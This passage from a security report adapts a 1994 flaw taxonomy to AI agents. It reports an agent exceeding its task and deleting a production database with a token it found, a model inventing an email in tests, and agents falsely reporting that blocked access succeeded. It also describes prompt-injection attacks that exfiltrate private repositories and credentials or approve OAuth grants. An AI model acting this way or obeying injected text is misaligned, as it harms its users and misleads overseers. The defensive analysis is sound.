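Some tools create new authority. An agent with permission to rent a server may also receive a credential for managing it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of a task that is allowed to spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the returned credential has administrator rights. The tool's definition has not changed, so a check for altered tools finds nothing.

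They divide such an acquisition into six steps. The agent proposes it, the system reserves the money or other resources, and the request goes out. The system then quarantines whatever comes back, works out what it can do, and then decides whether to activate it. Most existing checks stop at the request or the payment. Payment is a poor guide to the access an agent gains, since a free account can carry wide powers and a refund does not destroy a credential.

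In the server example, the flaw entered at issuance, when the provider created a credential that gave more access than the task allowed. The user's approval of the spending did not introduce it, because she approved a read-only machine. If the agent then gives the credential to a sub-agent that doesn't need it, the agent introduces a second flaw, at delegation. A runtime that activates whatever a provider returns has a third flaw, introduced during the runtime's development, which would remain after the provider replaced the credential.

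### Stored memory and text read during a task

Text is the hardest thing to assign a time to, because it can pass through several places before it does harm. Suppose a stranger sends the employee a message on Monday with a false address for the finance team. The assistant reads it on Tuesday and saves the address in its memory. On Friday, in a new session, the employee asks the assistant to send an invoice to finance, and it uses the stranger's address.

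The working rule for hostile code also applies here, so the record should describe the condition that let the text take effect. On Thursday, an inspector could have found a false entry in the agent's memory that would affect every later session. That entry is a condition in the system, so it gets a record under memory, dated Tuesday. Monday's message and Friday's invoice are part of the attack. The inspector could also have found the message in the mailbox, but its presence there violates no requirement because anyone may send mail.

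If the agent had read the message and acted on it within the same session, there would be no memory flaw to assign a time to. The text would be part of the attack, and the flaw would be whatever let a stranger's text direct how the agent used its authority. That flaw existed before the message arrived. The session class is for other temporary conditions, such as an approval that lasts until the employee closes the window. A record of either kind should still note when the text arrived, when the agent read it and when the agent acted, because these times show which logs to search.

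Santos-Grueiro points out that when PORTICO withdraws access to a file, whatever the agent has already read about it stays in the conversation. The agent can no longer open the file, but it may still repeat the contents. If it has saved them to memory, a later session can repeat them too, so the analyst needs both the date they were saved and the date access ended.

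## Assigning location: where the flaw lies

Seven of the eleven classes on Landwehr's location axis are parts of an operating system, so the axis fits the employee's assistant poorly. The runtime, the tool servers and the ticket system would all count as applications or support software, and an analyst classifying a hundred agent flaws would put nearly all of them in two or three classes.

The classes below replace the operating-system functions with the parts of an agent deployment. Both the classes and the correspondences in the last column are this report's proposals.

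| Part | What belongs there | Nearest 1994 class |
|---|---|---|
| Credential store | Files, environment settings, vaults and servers that hold keys and tokens | Operating system: file management, or identification and authentication |
| Authorization server | Login, consent, and the issue and cancellation of tokens | Operating system: identification and authentication |
| Agent runtime | The program around the model, with its tool permissions and approval prompts | Operating system: process management |
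| Model context | The text the model receives, including any saved memory the runtime adds | Operating system: memory management, by analogy only |
| Tool server | Programs that offer tools to agents | Support software: privileged utilities |
| Plug-in distribution channel | Registries and marketplaces that deliver tools and their updates | None |
| Agent-to-agent channel | Messages and authority that one agent passes to another | Operating system: device management, for the network connection only |
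| Service acted on | The mail provider, ticket system or database | None, if another organisation runs it |

Flaws in the computer an agent runs on still fit the location classes of the 1994 taxonomy. For instance, runc's leaked directory reference belongs under "privileged utilities" because runc is a shared program that separates containers on the host machine.

### How far the operating-system comparison goes

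*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent runtime to a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls which resources each program may use. In this comparison, tools correspond to system calls, files to permanent storage and the model's context to working memory. The model corresponds to the user, an untrusted actor whose requests the kernel has to check.

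The comparison concerns what each part does, and an agent's parts can be much less protected than an operating system's. A kernel runs with more privilege than the programs it supervises. But in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), the code that controls access to files ran with the same privilege as the code that processes incoming messages.

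Landwehr's location categories fit the model context least well. Its counterpart, memory management, keeps one program out of another's memory, so a flaw there in 1994 meant that this barrier had failed. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, with no barrier between them. The runtime can add a warning about injected instructions, but the warning is only more text in the context, and later text may override it. An analyst should therefore treat flaws in the model context as a new class, despite the analogy to memory management.

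The plug-in distribution channel has no counterpart on the 1994 axis, which located flaws in the system as installed. Agents now acquire much of their behaviour from marketplaces that offer *skills*, which are written instructions, sometimes with programs attached, for doing a new kind of task. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. The channel merits its own class because one poor check at a marketplace can affect everyone who installs from it.

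Landwehr's 1994 taxonomy has no location for an outside service because it classifies flaws within one system at a time. Its "device management" category, which includes networking, partly covers the channel between agents. It would cover a message that a stranger could read in transit, but not a sub-agent that receives a token for sending mail when it only has to summarise.

### Found, introduced and fixable

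The 1994 paper lets location mean either where someone introduced a flaw or where someone found it. That rarely matters when one manufacturer makes the whole system. In an agent deployment the two places may belong to different companies, and a third company may be the only one able to make the repair. The case record proposed here therefore has three location fields:

- **Found in:** the part an inspector would examine to see the condition.
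- **Introduced in:** the part whose design, code or settings created it.
- **Fixable in:** every part where a change would remove the condition, with the name of whoever controls that part.

Suppose the API key for tickets sits in a plain configuration file on the employee's laptop. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services don't support OAuth, so the tool server has to ask the user for a long-lived key, which users commonly supply through an insecure configuration file. The flaw is in the credential store, but the tool server's author introduced it if the server accepts a key only from that file. That author could make the server read the key from a vault, or the ticket service could offer short-lived tokens instead. An analyst who wrote only "configuration file" would probably assign the repair to the employee, who can't make either change.

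The Vercel case shows how the fields work when several companies are involved.

| Record | Found in | Introduced in | Fixable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted download could run on a computer with credentials | Staff computer (1994 classes) | The same computer's settings? | Staff computer (its owner) |
| B: intruder could obtain usable tokens | Credential store | Credential store? | Credential store (Context.ai or a supplier); authorization server (Google), if it can tie tokens to their holder |
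| C: standing grant with broad permissions | Authorization server | Authorization server, through the employee's consent? | Authorization server (Vercel's settings); agent runtime (Context.ai), by requesting less |
| D: customers' variables stayed readable | Credential store | Credential store | Credential store (Vercel); the customer can also mark a variable sensitive |

For record B, a token tied to its holder works only with a cryptographic key that the holder keeps, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Records B and C also show why Vercel and Context.ai could each blame the other without being wrong, since changes on both sides could have interrupted the attack.

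Counts should use the "found in" field because it seems to require the least guesswork: few locations in the 1994 collection have question marks. The "fixable in" field records a judgment about changes that may never have been tried. It also often has several entries, so it can't be counted in the same way.

### The OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat platforms such as Telegram, Discord and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories, or notices of vulnerabilities, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The project had become popular within weeks, before it had a mature process for handling advisories. They came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit, 150 more in the last twelve days of February,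 and 247 more by mid-April.

The study uses two axes. The first is the attack surface, the interface at which an attacker meets the system, which is divided into ten classes. The second is the stage of the attack, from initial access through execution and credential access to final impact. Five of the six stages come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The sixth, context manipulation, is new. In this stage, the attacker changes the text that the model reasons from, which leads it to request harmful actions.

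Only the attack-surface axis has a counterpart in the 1994 scheme, which is roughly location. The stages describe what an attacker does, so they don't show a flaw's genesis or time. Finding those for the 470 cases would require going back to the advisories.

| Attack surface | Advisories | Share | Part on the proposed axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which authenticates and routes all connections | 121 | 25.7% | Agent runtime |
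| Channel input, which receives chat messages and checks senders | 119 | 25.3% | Agent runtime |
| Command policy, which decides what commands may run | 77 | 16.4% | Agent runtime |
| Tool dispatch, which turns the model's requests into actions | 69 | 14.7% | Agent runtime |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% | Agent runtime, or the host computer |
| Plug-in and skill distribution | 28 | 6.0% | Plug-in distribution channel |
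| Model context | 11 | 2.3% | Model context |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% | Host computer (1994 classes) |
| Interface to the model's provider | 2 | 0.4% | Agent runtime, or model context |
| Communication between agents | 1 | 0.2% | Agent-to-agent channel |

The four largest surfaces all belong to the agent runtime and contain 386 of the advisories, or 82%. A single class for the runtime is therefore too coarse to guide a search. Landwehr and colleagues had the same problem with operating systems and subdivided them. The runtime should be subdivided too, and the four surfaces make usable subclasses: connection control, message intake, command policy and tool dispatch.

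Flaws in the container boundary are harder to assign a location. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw never enforced container isolation itself, so the strength of that isolation depended on how the container software was configured. The flaw lies in the runtime if the runtime passed on a dangerous setting, and in the host if the container software failed despite sound settings.

The credential store, the authorization server and the service acted on don't appear in the table because these advisories were all filed against OpenClaw. A flaw in a mail provider's login, for example, would be reported to the mail provider. The percentages therefore describe only OpenClaw's code, not how flaws are distributed over a whole deployment. They also changed quickly. In the February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy had the most, 46, but by April the gateway and channel input had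 each at least tripled and overtaken it. Part of that change probably reflects where researchers were looking.

An advisory isn't always a separate flaw, either. The command policy rests on the premise that permitted commands can be recognised from their text, and Suwansathit and colleagues trace a large family of bypasses to that premise. The repair test gives many records at the level of code, where developers have to patch each bypass separately, but only one at the level of design, where replacing the premise removes the whole family. Each record has to specify its level, and a count shouldn't mix the two. CVE and advisory counts also disagree. Pirch and colleagues give OpenClaw over 100 CVE entries, five of them critical, whereas the gateway alone has seven critical advisories.

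The "fixable in" field is useful for channel input because a flaw found in one place may be better fixed in another. OpenClaw had 15 adapters, one for each chat platform, and each checked the sender separately. The recurring mistake was relying on identity fields that can change on the platform. An inspector finds the flaw in one adapter, but repairing it there leaves the others unchanged, while one shared check in the runtime could cover them all. Suwansathit and colleagues see the same pattern throughout OpenClaw, where each layer makes trust decisions separately.

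It also lets attackers combine flaws. Three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, together gave attackers a path from a model's tool call to running code on the user's machine without authentication. Each flaw still gets its own record and location, with a note linking the three.

### Why the model context has only eleven

Injected instructions have dominated recent research on agent security, yet only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model context. The most likely explanation, inferred here, is that advisories tend to record defects that a code change can fix. A developer can fix a gateway that fails to check a token by adding the check. But when a model follows an instruction in a stranger's message, there may be no faulty line of code to correct, so a researcher has little to report and the project has no specific fix to release.

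The shared context in Pirch and colleagues' four agents supports this. It is a single design condition in each product, present in every session, yet it would add at most four entries to a catalogue. The command policy gained a new entry whenever someone found another way around it. Despite the low number, Suwansathit and colleagues call the context "structurally significant" because an attack there takes effect above every rule that the runtime enforces.

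Records of attacks have very different proportions from the advisories. In telemetry from AI workloads on its Azure cloud platform, Microsoft found that malicious link injection made up 52% of observed attack activity, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. Those are attempts, many of which may have failed, on systems unlike OpenClaw, so nobody can convert one set of percentages into the other. But jailbreaks work through the text a model reads, and their share alone is seven times the context's share of the advisories. The advisory count measures how often people found something to patch and is a poor measure of risk.

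The choice of field also matters for a malicious skill that reached OpenClaw users through the plug-in channel and acted entirely in the model's context, without touching the command policy. The study classifies all supply-chain findings under plug-in distribution. In the three-field record, the skill was introduced in the distribution channel, but an inspector could find it either in the marketplace before installation or in the context afterwards. This report proposes using the place nearest to the source, which agrees with the study.

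### Keys in configuration files

Ganesan's figures on tool servers come from a survey by the security company Astrix, described in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). The researchers collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model read each project's README file, which introduces the project to users. They reported that 88% of servers need credentials, in addition to the shares with fixed credentials (53%) and OAuth (8.5%).

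About 30% of the repositories did not hold a real server, so the "5,205 servers" Ganesan and others cite is too high. The language model could not identify the kind of credential used by 26.4% of servers. Fixed credentials, OAuth and unknown add up to 88%, so the shares seem to refer to all servers, including those that need no credential. Among those that need one, about 60% would then use a fixed credential, 10% OAuth, and 30% something unknown. The true share with fixed credentials could be well above 53%. Skverer also warns that the language model probably misclassified some servers that mention credentials without needing any. Astrix sells products for managing such credentials, though it did publish its method.

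A README shows what a server's author expects, so the survey measures design, not how many keys a stranger could read. Skverer found that 79% of the servers that take API keys read them from environment variables, as the Model Context Protocol recommends for local servers. Whether that is a flaw depends on who else can read the environment. A fixed key also doesn't mean that the server's code is defective. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 tool-server repositories contain an exploitable vulnerability, far below the share that use fixed keys.

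Ganesan cites 24,008 secrets leaked in MCP configuration files, a figure from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, a survey of public GitHub. Only about 9% of them were valid. The same survey found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets of all kinds in 2025, so MCP files account for a very small share of the total. Leaked secrets for AI services in general rose by 81%.

A leaked configuration file is a public copy of a credential store. Its owner can delete the copy, but anyone who has already read the key still has it. The lasting fix is to revoke the key at the authorization server or service that issued it, so the "fixable in" field should name that issuer.

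### Attackers who look for keys with agents

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes groups that used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. A client application uses such a secret to prove its identity to the authorization server, so anyone who holds the secret can act as that application, within its permissions. Microsoft observed agents doing so inside the organisations they had compromised.

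Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that, according to the investigation, someone at a single internet address used stolen but still valid application credentials from 28 October to sign in to the cloud accounts of downstream organisations. In one case the intruders took data and further credentials from cloud storage. Later in November, in *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), Microsoft named six groups that had abused the framework, including Salt Typhoon, and judged that it sped up work they were already doing.

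ARTEX, like the Lumma malware in the Vercel case, belongs in the description of the attack, not in the location fields. The record would be the same if a person had searched GitHub by hand. The flaw is the exposed secret, and its location is a public copy of a credential store. If the secret's owner knew about the leak and left the secret valid, there is a second flaw at the authorization server, dated to the day the owner learned of the leak. The applications in these attacks may not have been AI agents, but an agent that authenticates as itself can depend on the same kind of secret.

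Moses reports on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy servers captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, including the agents' operating memory from attack campaigns. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the attackers wanted the API keys that internet-facing AI applications use to reach model providers and other services. Decoys record what attackers try, so these captures can't show how many real systems lost a key.

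LiteLLM, one of the targets, is a *model gateway*, a server that passes an organisation's requests to the providers that host models. It holds the providers' keys so that each application doesn't need its own. (It is unrelated to OpenClaw's gateway, which is part of the runtime.) SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that model gateways attract attackers because they combine credentials, access to models and cloud permissions. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks on exposed gateways, including some that harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency.

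Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). This exposed the providers' keys and, in tests, also provided a route to cloud permissions. On the proposed axis, the flaw is in the credential store, because the gateway is valuable for the keys it holds for others. The gateway's operator introduced the flaw by leaving the example key in force. The "fixable in" entry lists both the operator, who can replace the key, and LiteLLM's developers, who could make the software refuse to start with it.

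An attack can involve a gateway without exploiting a flaw in the gateway's software. SiliconANGLE reports that Darktrace, a security company, investigated a suspicious incident in June 2026 and found no evidence linking it to published vulnerabilities in the LiteLLM gateway. An analyst who has only this information should leave "introduced in" blank.

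## Injected instructions and actions the model chose

Suppose the employee's assistant reads a stranger's message and then gives the stranger's application access to her account. The message isn't part of any program, the people who built the assistant meant no harm, and every credential check passes. Landwehr's taxonomy classifies a flaw by how, when and where it entered the system. Those categories fit this case poorly, and they fit even worse when an agent does damage with no attacker involved.

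Such cases fit poorly with five assumptions of the 1994 scheme: that a flaw is part of a program, that intent belongs to whoever introduced the flaw, that instructions are distinct from data, that an unauthorized action means a check failed, and that a flaw behaves the same way each time. Some of these assumptions are explicit in the 1994 paper, and others are only implicit in its classes. The existing classes can cover more of these cases than one might expect, so an analyst should try them before adding to the scheme.

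### A flaw is part of a program

Landwehr and colleagues write that a security flaw is generally a part of a program that can cause a system to violate its security requirements. In May 2025 a security company published an attack in which it is hard to find such a part. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has a public repository and several private ones, and who connects an agent to the official GitHub tool server. Anyone can file an issue on the public repository. The researchers filed one containing instructions and then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and copied details from them into a public pull request, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America. (This is the malicious issue that Ganesan lists as a 2025 incident, but the researchers staged it in demonstration repositories, so a case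 record should call it a demonstration.)

Each component worked as designed. GitHub served a public issue, the tool server passed it on, the token covered the private repositories, and the model acted on text in its context. Invariant Labs conclude that the tool server's code is not at fault and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by patching the server. That August, GitHub (2025) announced a safeguard that scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as tokens. This closes one route for stolen credentials, but the scan would presumably miss other private data, such as a salary.

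The 1994 definition of a Trojan horse comes close to describing this case. The planted issue looked like a bug report, but it exploited the rights of the agent's user, who could read private repositories that the issue's author could not. The user only wanted to see the open issues. If an analyst counts the issue's text as a program, it is a non-replicating Trojan horse and the taxonomy needs no change.

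However, that entry would lead to the wrong repair. Deleting the issue leaves the agent just as likely to follow the next one, which anyone can file. Howard objects to counting viruses as flaws for the same reason, and under the working rule for hostile code, the issue belongs in the description of the attack. The flaw is then a combination of conditions that may each be harmless alone: the agent reads strangers' text, can reach private data, and can write in public.

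The 1994 paper also cites an older definition by Landwehr, under which flaws are "any conditions or circumstances" that can lead to denial of service or to unauthorized disclosure, destruction or modification of data. The combination of text, token and tools meets that definition. It has no obvious location because no single part contains it, but the best entry under "found in" is the agent runtime, where the three parts come together.

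### Intent belongs to whoever introduced the flaw

Landwehr and colleagues did not want to attribute intentions to programs, so they used "malicious flaw" as shorthand for a flaw introduced by someone with malicious intent. They expected that analysts could tell malicious flaws from accidental ones in practice, because nobody is likely to write a Trojan horse by accident.

Someone might write text that misdirects an agent without meaning to. A colleague could write in a shared guide, in good faith, that the reader should clear a pending access review before going on, and an agent might then approve whatever request was waiting. An attacker could write the same sentence with the same result. The analyst can't tell the author's intent from the words, but doesn't need to, because the working rule already treats the text as part of the attack. The flaw's genesis depends on the people who built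 and configured the agent.

The assumption is harder to apply to damage that nobody intended. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had given it a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent didn't ask for help. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database, all within nine seconds.

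Railway, the company that hosted the database, published its own account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's API honoured it as it would a request from an automated deployment script. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but the page for creating them didn't make the difference obvious. The API also deleted volumes immediately, whereas the dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the delay to the API, and it recovered the customer's data. (SecureWorld says the backups disappeared with the volume. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies elsewhere.)

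Landwehr's older definition of a security flaw covers a case with no attacker, because data can be destroyed without authorization even when nobody is hostile. Weber, Karger and Paradkar would probably exclude such a case, since they define a vulnerability by what a hostile party can do. Including it is more useful, because an attacker who found the same token could have made the same call, and the owner would need the same repairs.

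Two of the conditions behind the deletion fit the existing classes:

- The account-wide token was in a file that the agent could read. Its genesis is inadvertent, with a question mark, because there is no evidence that whoever created it knew how much it allowed. The flaw entered at issue.
- The API deleted volumes with no way to undo it. From Railway's viewpoint this is intentional but non-malicious, since Railway had built a safer version of the same operation for its dashboard.

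Neither record includes the fact that the agent went beyond its task, which an ordinary script would not have done. A model's tendency to do this is also a condition that an inspector could have found by testing the day before. Anthropic had already tested for it. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes computer tasks that staff made impossible to complete as intended, to see whether the model would work around the obstacle without asking. Opus 4.6 did so more often than earlier models, even when its standing instructions discouraged it. For example, when asked to forward an e-mail that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote and sent one using invented information.

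Those tests used graphical interfaces, not Cursor, so we can't use them to predict how often an agent like Crane's would delete something. But they show that the tendency existed before PocketOS lost its database. The 1994 scheme has no good genesis class for this tendency, because it came from training and nobody planted it or wrote it into a specification. The closest entry is "Inadvertent: other logic error?" The proposed location axis has no class for the model itself either, so the record should leave location blank and describe the model's part in a separate field.

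A coding assistant has also exposed credentials without an attacker. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that when the assistant couldn't find its configuration file, it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The article is tagged with a product of NordLayer, a security vendor, so the case may come from a company with something to sell.

### Instructions are distinct from data

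In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two Johns Hopkins researchers, published an attack he called "Comment and Control". It worked against three agents that run on GitHub's automation service, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Text in a pull-request title, an issue or a comment led each agent to reveal credentials from its environment through GitHub. The Claude and Gemini agents started automatically when the text arrived, but Copilot started only after a user assigned the issue to it.

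Validation error, the obvious class in Landwehr's taxonomy, fits these injections less well than it fits the flaw in Nx's workflow, where the attackers' commands also arrived in the title of a pull request. A command interpreter has a fixed grammar, so a programmer can mark the title as plain text, and no wording can then turn it into a command. Language models have no equivalent mark, since any label is only more text. The developer also can't list the valid titles in advance, since an agent that reviews pull requests has to read whatever people write. Guan calls the injection "not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process".

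The vendors' repairs were narrow. Google added warnings to the model's standing instructions, and Anthropic removed one tool from its review agent. Guan told SecurityWeek that the Gemini agent still had the same capabilities and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

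If the limitation is known, the class for intentional but non-malicious flaws is a better candidate than validation error. Injection closely resembles the covert channels in that class, which arise from resource sharing that designers want. Landwehr and colleagues note that the covert channels hardest to eliminate come from meeting essential requirements. An agent likewise has to act on some of the text it reads. Its makers know that a stranger's text can steer it too, and they can often give it fewer tools or keep credentials out of its reach. Under the rule for broad settings, not limiting the agent in these ways when they could counts as a choice.

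This report therefore proposes classifying a flaw that lets text steer an agent as "intentional but non-malicious" in genesis, with a question mark if the maker had no narrower design available. The credentials in the agents' environment are a separate flaw and need their own record.

Even this class describes only the agent's design, not whose instructions the agent followed. An agent that leaks a key because of a stranger's comment gets the same classification as one that leaks it because its own user pasted in a bad instruction.

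### An unauthorized action means a check failed

Most of the 1994 classes for inadvertent flaws involve a check that a program omitted, misplaced or applied too early. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested a case where every existing check passes but the user's account is still left open to a third party.

The agents in the experiment operate a web browser in which the user is already signed in. Hossen built them on browser-use, an open-source framework that gives the model each page as text. He ran them in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The main evaluation has 370 completed runs across two scenarios.

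In the *consent* scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize a page about a planned billing export. An attacker has added a two-sentence note presenting an access review as a required step before the work can continue. The review is a consent screen on another site, where an outside application requests access to the user's account. Approving the request creates a lasting grant of access that the user never mentioned.

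In the *webhook* scenario, the user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. A webhook is an address to which a service automatically sends notices of events in an account. The attacker's note in the guide supplies a webhook address. The user has delegated the setup work but hasn't said where the service should send notices of her billing events.

Hossen included three controls. A *benign* control kept the user's task but replaced the attacker's note with a harmless one. In an *authorized* control, the user's own task named the application and account, or the webhook address. In a *near-miss* control, used only for consent, the task named one account and the page requested access to another.

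Hossen also tried two defences. The first was an instruction to the model that only the user's task could authorize an approval and that page text was untrusted. The second was a check at the service, which Hossen calls the *authority envelope gate*. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorizes (the application and account, or the webhook address). It refuses any request that isn't on the list. If the task is only to write a summary, the list is empty.

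| Test | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 completed | 95.1% to 100% |
| Benign control | 0 of 92 sent a request | 0% to 3.9% |
| Attack, instruction to the model, neutral pages | 7 of 10 completed | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| Attack, instruction to the model, labelled pages | 1 of 10 completed | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| Attack, check at the service | 0 of 70 completed | 0% to 5.1% |
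| Authorized control, check at the service | 73 of 73 completed | 95.1% to 100% |
| Near miss, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 requested the wrong account | 47.8% to 100% |
| Near miss, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 8 requested the wrong account | 0% to 36.9% |

Hossen gives the intervals for the two tests of the instruction. The others are calculations made here with the same method (Clopper-Pearson), which finds the range of underlying rates compatible with a count. For zero completions in 70 runs, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which 70 failures in a row would have a probability of only 2.5%:

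(1 − *p*)^70 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 5.1%

The 73 undefended attacks consist of 53 consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. Both these attacks and the 70 runs with the check pool different models and pages, so the intervals for both are rough. The benign control is stronger for webhooks than for consent because the 20 benign webhook runs kept the link to the settings page, while the harmless consent page had no link to the access review.

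The interval for the check also needs careful interpretation, because the check is a fixed comparison and not a model's judgment. No attack request could match an empty list, so more runs would mainly confirm that the code works. The agent's behaviour is more informative, because it stayed the same when the service's answer changed. The agent sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs and sometimes repeated it after a refusal, for a total of 103 requests.

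If a check failed in the undefended runs, the 1994 class for identification and authentication is the natural candidate, because Hossen's service checked only whether the request came from the user's session, and adding a comparison stopped the attack. Web security has a precedent in cross-site request forgery, where another site causes a user's browser to send a request with her login attached. Developers treat this as a missing check at the server.

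A server can detect a forged request because it didn't come from the server's own form, but Hossen's agent opens the genuine page and presses the genuine button, so its request looks just like the user's. The service would need the user's task to tell the two apart. An ordinary service never receives the task, so it can't have failed to check it. The old class therefore fits only a service that gets the list and ignores it. For other services, "identification and authentication?" is the closest available entry, and the time of introduction is the requirements stage. The people who specified consent screens assumed that a click came from the account holder, and nobody required the service to tell her click from an agent's.

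Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real services. Hossen ran the test site on a local machine, with no login step and no request to sign in again before an approval. The site recorded approvals but issued no tokens. The software that turned tasks into lists recognised only two sentence forms, so the 73 authorized runs don't show that a program can extract the right list from ordinary requests. The check didn't compare the scope of access with the user's task. Each scenario in the main evaluation used a single note. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and both companies have released stronger models since the tests.

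The consent screen offered little protection. It displayed a scope identifier containing the word "privileged" in all 53 undefended consent approvals, and in ten of them it also displayed an instruction to the reader to review the request before approving it.

The agents' reports to the user were also unreliable. In two of the 53 consent attacks that the service blocked, the agent said that the access had gone through. This is a reason to be cautious about the PocketOS agent's widely quoted "confession", which it wrote after the deletion. An analyst should take the order of events from the service's logs and check any explanation an agent gives of its own behaviour.

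### A flaw behaves the same way each time

Most of the flaws in the 1994 collection work every time someone meets the conditions. For example, a print command that deletes any file the user names will do so on every run. Serialization flaws are an exception, since an attacker who swaps a file between the check and the use may need several attempts to get the timing right. The taxonomy classifies these flaws by the condition that allows the attack, regardless of how often the attack succeeds. An analyst could likewise classify an agent's susceptibility to injected text as the flaw and treat the success rate as a detail of the attack.

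It is harder to tell whether a repair has succeeded when the repair is an instruction to a model rather than a change to code. A programmer can close a serialization flaw by locking the file, and can explain why no timing will defeat the lock. The defensive instruction that Hossen gave to Claude Haiku 4.5 has no such guarantee. With that instruction, 1 of 10 attacks completed on pages where web addresses named the parties' roles, hidden markup labelled the note as untrusted, and the consent screen used standard OAuth vocabulary. On pages without these labels, 7 of 10 completed. A tester who saw only the labelled pages would probably have called the instruction a good defence.

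The samples are small, and the two intervals overlap. Fisher's exact test, applied here to the counts, gives a probability of about 0.02 for a difference at least this large if the pages had no effect. The gap is therefore probably real, but the versions differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. On the neutral pages, the same test gives about 0.21 for the comparison between 7 of 10 with the instruction and 10 of 10 without it, so the instruction may have had no effect there.

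Attack success rates also varied with the model and the wording. On the labelled pages with no defence, all ten attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but only four of ten did on GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. A less direct note in small print worked in four of ten runs on Haiku and in none of ten on GPT-5.4.

An analyst therefore learns little from a few failed attempts to reproduce an attack. If the attack succeeds 40% of the time, three attempts will all fail about one time in five (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Changing the model can also make a flaw more or less dangerous, even if the runtime, its permissions and the pages it reads stay the same. A record marked only "flaw present" or "flaw repaired" omits information that the next analyst will need.

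### Three added fields

This report proposes three additions to the case record. They go beside the three classes and don't replace them.

- **Authority from:** the person or organisation whose rights the action used, and the credential that carried them.
- **Designation from:** whoever named the object, recipient or request on which the agent or attacker used that authority.
- **Model's choice:** "necessary" if the harm required the model to select an action outside the user's task, and otherwise "not necessary". If it was necessary, the analyst adds the measured rate, with the number of runs, the model, the date and any defence, or writes "not measured".

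The first two draw on a distinction in the review by Surapani and colleagues, who keep one graph of who holds authority and who passed it on, and another of where content came from and where it can flow. They argue that at each tool call, the system should use the authority graph to find what authority is available and the content graph to decide whether the content behind the request may use it.

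To decide whether the model's choice was necessary for the harm, an analyst can imagine replacing the model with a program that does exactly what the user asked. If the harm would still occur, the choice wasn't necessary. With postmark-mcp, for instance, the user wanted to send an e-mail, and the hostile tool would have copied it no matter which program called the tool.

| Case | Authority from | Designation from | Model's choice |
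|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift theft | Customers, through OAuth tokens | The thieves | Not necessary |
| postmark-mcp | Users, through their mail credentials | The impostor who published the package | Not necessary |
| GitHub MCP demonstration | The user, through a token covering private repositories | The author of the issue | Necessary; not measured |
| PocketOS deletion | The account holder, through an account-wide token | The model | Necessary; not measured |
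| Webhook registration | The user, through the signed-in session | The author of the note | Necessary; 20 of 20 without a defence (83.2% to 100%) |

The entries for authority and designation differ for a confused deputy such as Hardy's compiler. They also differ when a thief uses a stolen token, as when the Drift thieves used customers' authority on records that the thieves chose themselves. The field for the model's choice distinguishes that theft from an injection. It also distinguishes both from PocketOS, where no outsider named the volume to delete.

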